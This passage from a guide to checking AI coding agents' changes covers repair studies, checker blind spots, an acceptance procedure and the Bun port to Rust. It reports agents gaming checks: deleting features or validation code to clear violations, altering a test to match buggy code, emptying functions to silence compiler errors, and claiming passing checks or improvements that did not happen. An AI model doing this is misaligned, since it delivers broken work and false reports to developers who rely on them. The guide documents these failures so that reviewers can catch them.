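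About a quarter of the failed runs the researchers analysed ran out of time. In 21%, the rule didn't model the flaw properly. For example, one agent planned to follow the possible paths through the code but wrote a simple pattern match that ignored locks and conditions. Another 16% failed because of too many false alarms.

The requirement about sound working makes the scores stricter than most users would need. When the researchers dropped both this requirement and the one that a run end normally, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate in OpenCode rose from 39.7% to 48.7%.

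Agents also did much worse when they couldn't test their rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 39.7% to 13.3% when the results of compiling and scanning were hidden, although the conditions of the runs differed somewhat.

These results are weak evidence about migration rules. A rule for a memory error may have to track a value through several functions, whereas the shop's rule only has to match a name. The benchmark also left out newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. But developers still need to run a new migration rule on unrelated code and read what it reports.

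### When a lint fix breaks other files

An edit that fixes a lint error can require changes elsewhere in the code. *Refactoring made right*, from the makers of the AI coding tool Kiro, gives an example. A user asks an agent to fix the lint errors in `text_helpers.py`, where the function `normalizeText` should be `normalize_text` under Python's naming convention. If the agent renames it only in that file, the lint error goes away, but `api/routes.py` and `services/indexer.py` still import the old name and crash.

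A linter that checks one file at a time then reports no errors in any file, even though the fix broke the program. Kiro's remedy is to use the code editor's rename command, as CoRenameAgent does. The post promotes that feature and doesn't measure how often agents make the mistake.

Most lint fixes probably carry less risk. The agent built by Joos and colleagues resolved 968 warnings, and only 27 of them needed edits in more than one file. In one case, the rule advised making a public field private, so each direct read of that field in other classes had to be replaced with a call to a new method. Their system accepts a fix only if the project builds, the warning disappears, no new warnings appear, and the tests pass. In Java, the build catches most leftover references. Python has no such step, so a reviewer should run Pylint or a type checker after any lint fix that renames something.

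### Repairing violations with and without a checker's findings

Many rules govern how a project is organised. For example, a rule might forbid code that stores data from importing code that serves web pages. Agents can break such rules without failing any tests. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested whether agents repair these violations better when an external checker reports them. The checker, CodeAssure, is sold by a company Wynter is affiliated with.

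The study used 30 pull requests to ten open-source projects in five languages. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of them and left five correct. Three Claude models worked on every pull request in Claude Code, five times under each condition:

- Working alone, the agent had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems.
- With the checker, the agent had to fix CodeAssure's findings, which gave the location of each violation and the goal of the repair but no patch. If findings remained, it got a second session.

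A run counted as a success if every planted defect was gone, the feature was still there and the code compiled.

| Model | Success alone | Success with findings | Runs that deleted the feature, alone | Runs that deleted the feature, with findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

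The findings raised the success rate by 43 to 48 percentage points. Sonnet with the findings repaired twice as many runs as Fable without them, at about a fifth of the cost per change ($0.17 compared with $0.91).

The gain came almost entirely from rules that the code doesn't reveal. This table adds up the three models' runs, counted before the check that the code compiles:

| Kind of defect | Repaired alone | Repaired with findings |
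|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code, such as a renamed function with old callers | 44 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Breach of a project convention | 52 of 120 | 118 of 120 |
| Breach of an architecture rule | 37 of 135 | 121 of 135 |
| Several defects in one pull request | 17 of 75 | 70 of 75 |

Typical missed updates belong in the first row, where the agents needed almost no help. However, that row covers only three pull requests, and the agents had explicit instructions to look for problems in a small change.

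Part of the gain may come from simply having the rules. Wynter had configured CodeAssure with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke, while agents working alone mostly had to infer the rules. The study didn't test an agent that was given the same rules in writing. The two conditions also differed in their instructions and in the second session.

The same advantage explains why CodeAssure detected all 31 defects, while nine free tools run without project-specific rules together detected only 8. Of the seven Python defects, Ruff detected none and Pylint detected one. GitHub Copilot's code review, which also lacked the rules, left success at 32% for Haiku and 46% for Sonnet.

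### Clearing a violation by deleting the feature

Fable alone deleted or emptied a file added by the pull request, or reversed one of the pull request's renames, in 35% of its runs. Deleting the new code removes the violation, so Fable would have scored 80% instead of 45% if the score had depended only on whether the violation was gone.

CodeAssure reports such deletions to the agent. When Wynter turned that check off, deletions rose from 7 to 19 for Haiku, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet and from 0 to 17 for Fable. Success fell by 15, 21 and 8 points, though the fall for Fable could be due to chance.

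Agents also sometimes satisfied a rule by deleting functionality. In two Python pull requests, a file that describes data imported code from a layer it wasn't allowed to use. In 21 runs across all the conditions, the agent kept the file but deleted the validation step that needed the import. When a violation disappears, a reviewer should therefore check that the behaviour the developer asked for is still there.

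### Edits to changes that had no defect

Agents working alone on the five correct pull requests edited the code in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another 5. With CodeAssure, which reported nothing to fix, they made no changes in any of the 75 runs. The instructions may explain much of this difference, because the agents working alone had to look for problems, while those with CodeAssure had an empty list. Still, this result, like that of the contest-program experiment with weaker models, is a reason to avoid asking an agent for an open-ended review of finished work.

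### When the list of findings is incomplete

In one planted defect, a typical missed update, a pull request added a required input to a shared function but left four calls without it. CodeAssure reported only one of the four. In four of its five runs with CodeAssure, Haiku corrected only that call, and CodeAssure then reported no remaining findings. Without CodeAssure, Haiku repaired the defect in every run. Sonnet and Fable gave the input a default value in every run, which made all four calls valid again.

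Pylint, which is free, had found all four calls. CodeAssure's developers have since changed it to report all four, but any checker can have a similar gap. An agent that receives findings should therefore search for the same fault elsewhere.

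## Combining the checks to decide whether a change is finished

The agent in the shop example left nine dependent places unchanged. The table shows which checks reveal each one. "Yes" means the check's output points to the place, even if someone still has to work out that the code there is wrong.

| Missed update | Text search for `get_price` | Linter | Type checker, plain numbers | Type checker, money class | Tests |
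|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes: a test checks the tax on a real price |
| Discount | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes: a test expects a 5-dollar voucher to take off 5 dollars |
| Shipping threshold | Yes | No | No | Yes | No: the only test uses an 80-dollar order |
| Monthly report script | Yes | No | No | No: it has no annotations | No: the test only counts rows |
| Loyalty plugin | Yes: the name is in a string | No | No | No: it looks up the function while running | Yes: a test checks the points |
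| Browser code | No: it contains only the JSON field's name | No | No | No: it is JavaScript | No: no test runs it with the server |
| Database column | No: the old rows are data | No | No | No: the old rows are data | No: the tests start with an empty database |
| Configuration value | No: it is a bare number | No | No | No: it is in a data file | No: the tests set their own limit |
| API document | Yes: it names the function | No | No | No: it is ordinary text | No: nothing runs it |
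| Places found | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The linter here is Ruff or Pylint, and the type checker is mypy. Both use default settings, and only findings that are new since the switch count. With plain numbers, neither finds anything, because the function keeps its name and mypy accepts an `int` wherever the old code expects a `float`. They would do much better after a different change, such as adding a required input. The test results depend entirely on which tests the shop has. These tests use the real price function instead of a stand-in.

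Text search finds more places than the other checks, but it gives the least information about each one. Its results also include the receipt page and the cart total, which the agent has already updated, and the comment about a supplier's function.

With plain numbers, the linter, type checker and tests together find three places: the tax, the discount and the plugin. With the money class, they also find the shipping threshold and the monthly report, which makes five. The monthly report's weak test only counts rows, but it now fails because the script crashes at its first calculation. Text search also finds the API document. None of the checks finds the browser code, the database column or the configuration value.

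### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

Text search misses three of the nine places, and the money class and the tests miss six each. If these misses were independent, the share that escapes all three would be:

3/9 × 6/9 × 6/9 ≈ 0.15

That is between one and two places out of nine. In fact three escape, because the same places are hard for every check.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the general rule. Each fault has one probability that method A misses it and another that method B misses it. They assume that, for any particular fault, a miss by A makes a miss by B no more or less likely. Across all faults:

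share that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

If the faults that are hard for A to catch also tend to be hard for B, the covariance is positive and more faults escape both checks than multiplying their miss rates would predict. For text search and tests in the shop, the sum is 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33, or three places out of nine.

The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for faults by reading code and 36 looked by testing. The two programs each contained eight planted faults.

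| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults that code reading missed | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Share that testing missed | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Share that both would miss if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Share that both would miss, calculated fault by fault | 19.9% | 17.9% |

In the second program, the methods complemented each other. One particular fault escaped 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers. One round of each method works better than two rounds of either. By the same calculation, two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of that program's faults undetected, and two rounds of testing would leave 32.9%.

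The experiment supports using different kinds of checks. But the researchers chose only faults that either method could detect, so their experiment excludes faults that every check misses, like the last three in the shop.

### Blind spots that the checks share

The shop's linter, type checker and tests all work mainly from the Python code in one repository. They tend to miss the same three kinds of place:

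- Configuration. The program reads the limit of 500 when it starts, but the tests replace it with their own value so that they always give the same result.
- Stored data. Tests usually create a fresh database, so they contain no rows from before the change.
- Other repositories. If the browser code has its own repository, its tests probably use a saved sample of the JSON, which still contains dollars. Those tests go on passing.

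Different checks can also all lack the same information. The free tools in Wynter's comparison, for example, missed most of the planted defects, mainly because they didn't have the projects' own rules.

A further check is therefore most useful if it examines something the others don't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of research and practice, recommends this kind of check and notes that asking another model to judge the same evidence adds little. In the shop, one test that runs the browser code against the real server would add more than a second linter.

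### The Patchwork study

In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) looked for faults that arise when new code doesn't fit the rest of a repository. They took 60 tasks from ten open-source Python and TypeScript projects. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 336 pieces of code ("generations") for these tasks, from prompts with varying amounts of background.

The researchers then ran their own detectors, which compare the new code with the project's imports, function calls, configuration, data definitions and other parts. The detectors reported 67 structural failures in 42 of the 336 generations. Type checkers found two of these, and tests, security scanners and simple text patterns found none, so the ordinary checks together missed 65 (97%).

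| Kind of failure | Reported by the detectors | Also found by type checkers |
|---|---|---|
| A missing file, return value or data field | 29 | 2 |
| Two files that disagree, for example about a field's name | 18 | 0 |
| A configuration key that the project doesn't declare | 12 | 0 |
| A package that doesn't exist or that the project doesn't declare | 3 | 0 |
| A call to an internal function that doesn't exist or takes different inputs | 3 | 0 |
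| A name that the project doesn't define | 2 | 0 |

All 12 configuration failures occurred when the prompt did not contain the files the task required. This fits the finding by Mohammadi and colleagues that agents guess when they lack a fact, though 12 cases is a small sample.

### What the 97% figure measures

The figure covers only the set of 67 that the researchers' own detectors defined, so it doesn't mean that ordinary checks miss 97% of all faults in AI-written code. The researchers built most of those detectors for problems that existing tools handle poorly. A wrong calculation that made a test fail would be in the set only if it also matched one of the detectors' categories.

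Suppose the 336 generations also contained 200 faults of other kinds, all of which the tests caught. The ordinary checks would then have missed 65 of 267 faults, or 24%. The study doesn't measure how many such faults there were, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Other studies find many faults that ordinary checks do catch. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests by agents and found that 99 had failed automated builds or tests. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) used saved changes, conversations with AI tools and interviews to classify faults that developers had blamed on AI. Their categories include syntax errors and calls to functions that don't exist, which compilers and type checkers often report.

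The Patchwork result has other weaknesses:

- The researchers checked 20 of the 67 failures by hand. For the other 47, they refined the detectors until they had removed the patterns they recognised as false alarms.
- They ran the ordinary checks before installing the projects' dependencies. Many tests can't run in that state. mypy normally reports an import it can't find, but without the dependencies every outside package looks missing, so the researchers may have turned that report off.
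- A configuration key that is absent from the repository may still exist on the server. Developers often keep passwords and access keys out of the repository on purpose.
- Both models date from 2024, and they wrote code from a prompt instead of working in an agent's loop. A current agent would have a chance to run the program and notice a missing key.

Mothukuri and Parizi also ran the detectors on 43 public repositories written largely by AI and reported 1,152 findings in 35 of them. The largest group, 474 findings, came from the package detector, which assumes that a Python package has the same name as its import. The researchers acknowledge that this is sometimes false. For example, a project that imports `yaml` should declare the package PyYAML, but the detector could report that correct declaration as a fault.

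The study still shows that ordinary checks can miss faults of this kind. One of the 43 repositories, a web application called hypertropher-app, passed strict type checking and a security scan. But its code reads four environment variables (settings stored outside the program) that no file in the repository declares. TypeScript's compiler accepts this because it can't check which variables will exist when the program runs.

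### Checking configuration keys and data schemas

Two of the detectors suggest inexpensive ways to cover configuration and data. The configuration detector works as follows:

1. It finds each place where the code reads an environment variable in a way that fails if the variable is missing.
2. It drops the places that handle a missing value, for example by supplying a default.
3. It collects the variables that the project declares in its settings files.
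4. It reports every variable that the code reads but the project doesn't declare.

A project can write a simple version of this itself. The following script omits step 2 and adds the reverse comparison. It assumes that `.env.example` lists the names of all the project's variables:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

code = "\n".join(p.read_text() for p in Path("shop").rglob("*.py"))
used = set(re.findall(r'os\.environ\["(\w+)"\]', code))
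declared = set(re.findall(r"^(\w+)=", Path(".env.example").read_text(), re.M))

print("Read but not declared:", sorted(used - declared))
print("Declared but not read:", sorted(declared - used))
```

A *schema* defines the fields that some data contains. The schema detector compares the fields that one part of the program provides with the fields that another part reads, and reports any that are read but not provided. For example, if the server sends `username` but the browser code reads `user_name`, it would report `user_name`.

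Neither detector would find the shop's missed updates, because both compare names and the switch changed only what the numbers mean. The limit of 500 still exists under the same key, and the browser code still reads a field that the server sends.

The remedy is again to use a new name, as with renaming `get_price` to `get_price_cents`. If the agent renames the JSON field from `price` to `price_cents`, a schema check reports the browser code that still reads `price`. If it renames the configuration key from `REVIEW_LIMIT` to `REVIEW_LIMIT_CENTS` in the code, the script above reports that nothing declares the new key. A new database column, `price_cents`, keeps the new values separate from the old ones.

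Renaming has a cost, because programs outside the company may also read the JSON. The server can send both fields until they have switched.

### An acceptance procedure

A developer can carry out the procedure below by hand or have the harness run most of it. The agent that wrote the change shouldn't be the only judge of the result. Jarmak describes an experiment in which an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative.

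1. Record the starting point. In a clean copy of the project, save the type errors, linter findings and test results before the agent edits anything. Write the list of dependent places at the same time.

```
mypy . > before-mypy.txt
ruff check . > before-ruff.txt
pytest -rA > before-tests.txt
```

2. Run fast checks after each edit. These are the type checker, the linter and the tests closest to the edited code. The Pyrefly team found that agents made the best use of type errors at this point. The evidence that running selected tests prevents regressions is weaker, as the TDAD trials showed.

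3. Run slow checks before accepting the change. These include the full test suite, tests that run several programs together, and a trial of any database change on a copy of the real data. If other repositories use the changed code, run their tests against the new version.

4. Compare the results with the starting point. Compare errors by file and message and ignore line numbers, since adding a line moves every error below it. For tests, there are five cases:

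| Before the change | After the change | What it probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Passed | The change kept the behaviour that this test checks |
| Failed | Passed | The change fixed the problem, unless someone weakened the test |
| Passed | Failed | The change broke something, or the test is out of date |
| Failed | Failed | The problem is older, but it may hide new damage in the same code |
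| Existed | Missing or skipped | Someone must explain why |

5. Settle every entry on the list of dependent places, with either an edit or a reason to leave it alone.

6. Inspect the patch for edits that silence a check without fixing the problem. These are new suppression comments, looser types such as `Any`, deleted features, altered tests and changes to the settings of the checks themselves. The first command below finds many of the suppressions and loosened types in Python, and the second lists deleted files:

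```
git diff main | grep -E '^\+.*(type: ignore|noqa|ruff: ignore|cast\(|Any|skip|xfail)'
git diff main --diff-filter=D --name-only
```

7. After any further edit, run the checks again. Jarmak advises tying each result to one exact version of the code, because even a small edit can invalidate it.

If a check fails, the developer should give the agent the name of the failing test or the error text, because such external feedback led to real repairs in BOBA-Bench.

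### Making sure that the checks ran

The person accepting the change should run the final checks or read their recorded output rather than rely on the agent's summary. In *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews records of agents' work, 13 of 32 reviews found claims about checks that were overstated or impossible to verify. Some agents reported success after a check had failed, and others said the code compiled without having compiled it. The sample is small, but rerunning a check usually takes little effort. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests, advises reviewers to open any test or log cited in the description and confirm that it covers the changed behaviour.

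A command can also report success without checking anything. Jarmak notes that some test runners do this when they find no tests, and that a chain of commands can discard an earlier failure. The number of tests should therefore be the same as before the change, unless someone can explain the difference.

A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran 3.2% of builds without changing the code, and 67.7% of those reruns gave a different result. Developers mostly rerun builds they already distrust, so the share of results that change would be much lower if all builds were rerun.

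Rerunning an unreliable test is reasonable if every attempt is recorded. An agent that reruns a test until it passes and reports only the last result may be hiding an intermittent fault in its own change. If a check couldn't run, its result should be reported as "unknown", which is neither a pass nor a reason to reject the code.

### What each outcome justifies

| Outcome | What a reviewer may conclude |
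|---|---|
| A check didn't run, or ran on another version | Nothing yet |
| There is a new error or failing test | The change isn't ready, or the check itself is out of date |
| There are no new linter findings | The code breaks none of the enabled rules that the linter could apply |
| There are no new type errors | The code that the type checker analysed uses values consistently with their types |
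| All tests pass | The program gives the expected results for the inputs that the tests try |
| Undoing one of the agent's updates makes a test fail | The tests would have revealed that missed update |
| Every entry on the list has a sound decision | The change is complete for all the dependent places that anyone has found |

Even when every outcome is good, a change may be incomplete, because the list may be missing a place that no check covers. But good outcomes narrow the remaining risk. For a change to the shop's prices, the reviewer can name the untested data and outside programs and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

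The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A change to the unit of every price needs a trial on a copy of the database, which would be unnecessary for an edit to the wording of the receipt page.

### The procedure applied to the shop

Suppose that before the switch to cents, mypy reports 4 errors and Ruff reports none. The shop has 214 tests, and 2 of them already fail because of an email problem. The list of dependent places has 12 entries.

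After the agent's first patch, mypy and Ruff give the same results as before. Three more tests fail, for the tax, the voucher and the loyalty points. On the list, three places have been updated and nine still have no decision. The developer can reject the patch because of the failing tests or because of the undecided places. Fixing the three failures won't be enough, since nine places are undecided.

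The developer sends the patch back with the list and asks for the money class and new names for the JSON field, the database column and the configuration key. When the agent changes `get_price`, mypy reports five new errors, in the receipt page, cart total, tax, discount and shipping code. The monthly report test also starts failing because the script crashes.

The agent works through these and reports that it has finished. mypy is back to its 4 old errors, and only the two email tests fail. The results now look perfect, but two updates are still wrong:

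- The discount code treats a 5-dollar voucher as 5 cents, and the agent has changed the expected price in the test to match. Reading the altered tests reveals this.
- The shipping code takes the number of cents out of the money object and compares it with 50. This satisfies mypy, and the test with an 80-dollar order still passes. The entry on the list states that the limit is in dollars, so the reviewer reads that line and sees that it should now be 5,000.

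The reviewer corrects the voucher test and adds a test that a 20-dollar order is charged for shipping. Both tests fail, and the agent fixes the code.

The slow checks cover the remaining places. A test with a real browser confirms that the page displays $3.34 for the cheese. The agent fills the new column on a copy of the database by multiplying the old prices by 100 and rounding, and the developer confirms that last month's revenue changes only by small rounding differences. The configuration script finds no undeclared keys, and someone checks that the new limit is 50,000. The reviewer also reads the API document, because no tool checks its meaning.

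The developer can now accept the change. An accountant's spreadsheet that reads the old database column could still cause trouble, since it isn't in any repository. If the shop deletes the column, the spreadsheet will visibly fail, which is easier to notice than wrong figures.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The shop's change is unusually hard to check automatically. For other changes, compilers and tests can do most of the checking, even across a very large repository. The best-documented example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory mistake. His account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), isn't independent, because Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, but it openly reports what went wrong.

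Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner and Claude first wrote a guide to translating each pattern and tried it on three files. Agents then translated all 1,448 files without compiling any of them. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, using a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released.

After the agents had sorted the code into about 100 separately compiled packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as a to-do list. For each package, a program ran the compiler once and saved the errors, grouped by file. One agent fixed them, two others reviewed the fixes, and a fourth applied the reviewers' corrections. The agents didn't run the compiler after every edit because so many were working at once that they would have interfered with each other.

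At first, some agents cleared errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and reports that both habits stopped within hours.

The next step was to run Bun's tests, which worked for both versions because they are written in TypeScript and run the finished program. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests, making about 1.4 million checks. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and all the Linux tests passed a day and a half later. Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms. No one had deleted or skipped a test, and Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that it would have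 taken three engineers about a year.

This is strong evidence that agents can finish a change across a whole repository when errors and failing tests show them what remains. But the conditions were very favourable. The program was supposed to behave exactly as before, so every existing test was still correct, whereas in the shop some tests had to change with the code. The port also replaced every Zig file, while the shop's missed updates were in old code that remained valid.

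By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside its brackets, but Rust's `debug_assert!` skips that code in release builds. One such assertion contained the code that added a file to a list Bun needs for updating web pages during development, so the feature worked in debug builds but failed in the release.

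As with the switch from dollars to cents, the code remained valid while its meaning changed. This is also a reason to run the slow checks on the exact version users will get.

Another regression came from work that an agent had marked as unfinished. The Zig code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048. The Rust version used blocks of 64, which the agent described in a comment as a stand-in until a later phase. The Rust code compiled and passed every test, but it cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A text search of the new code for words such as "placeholder", "stand-in" and "until" might have found the problem before release.
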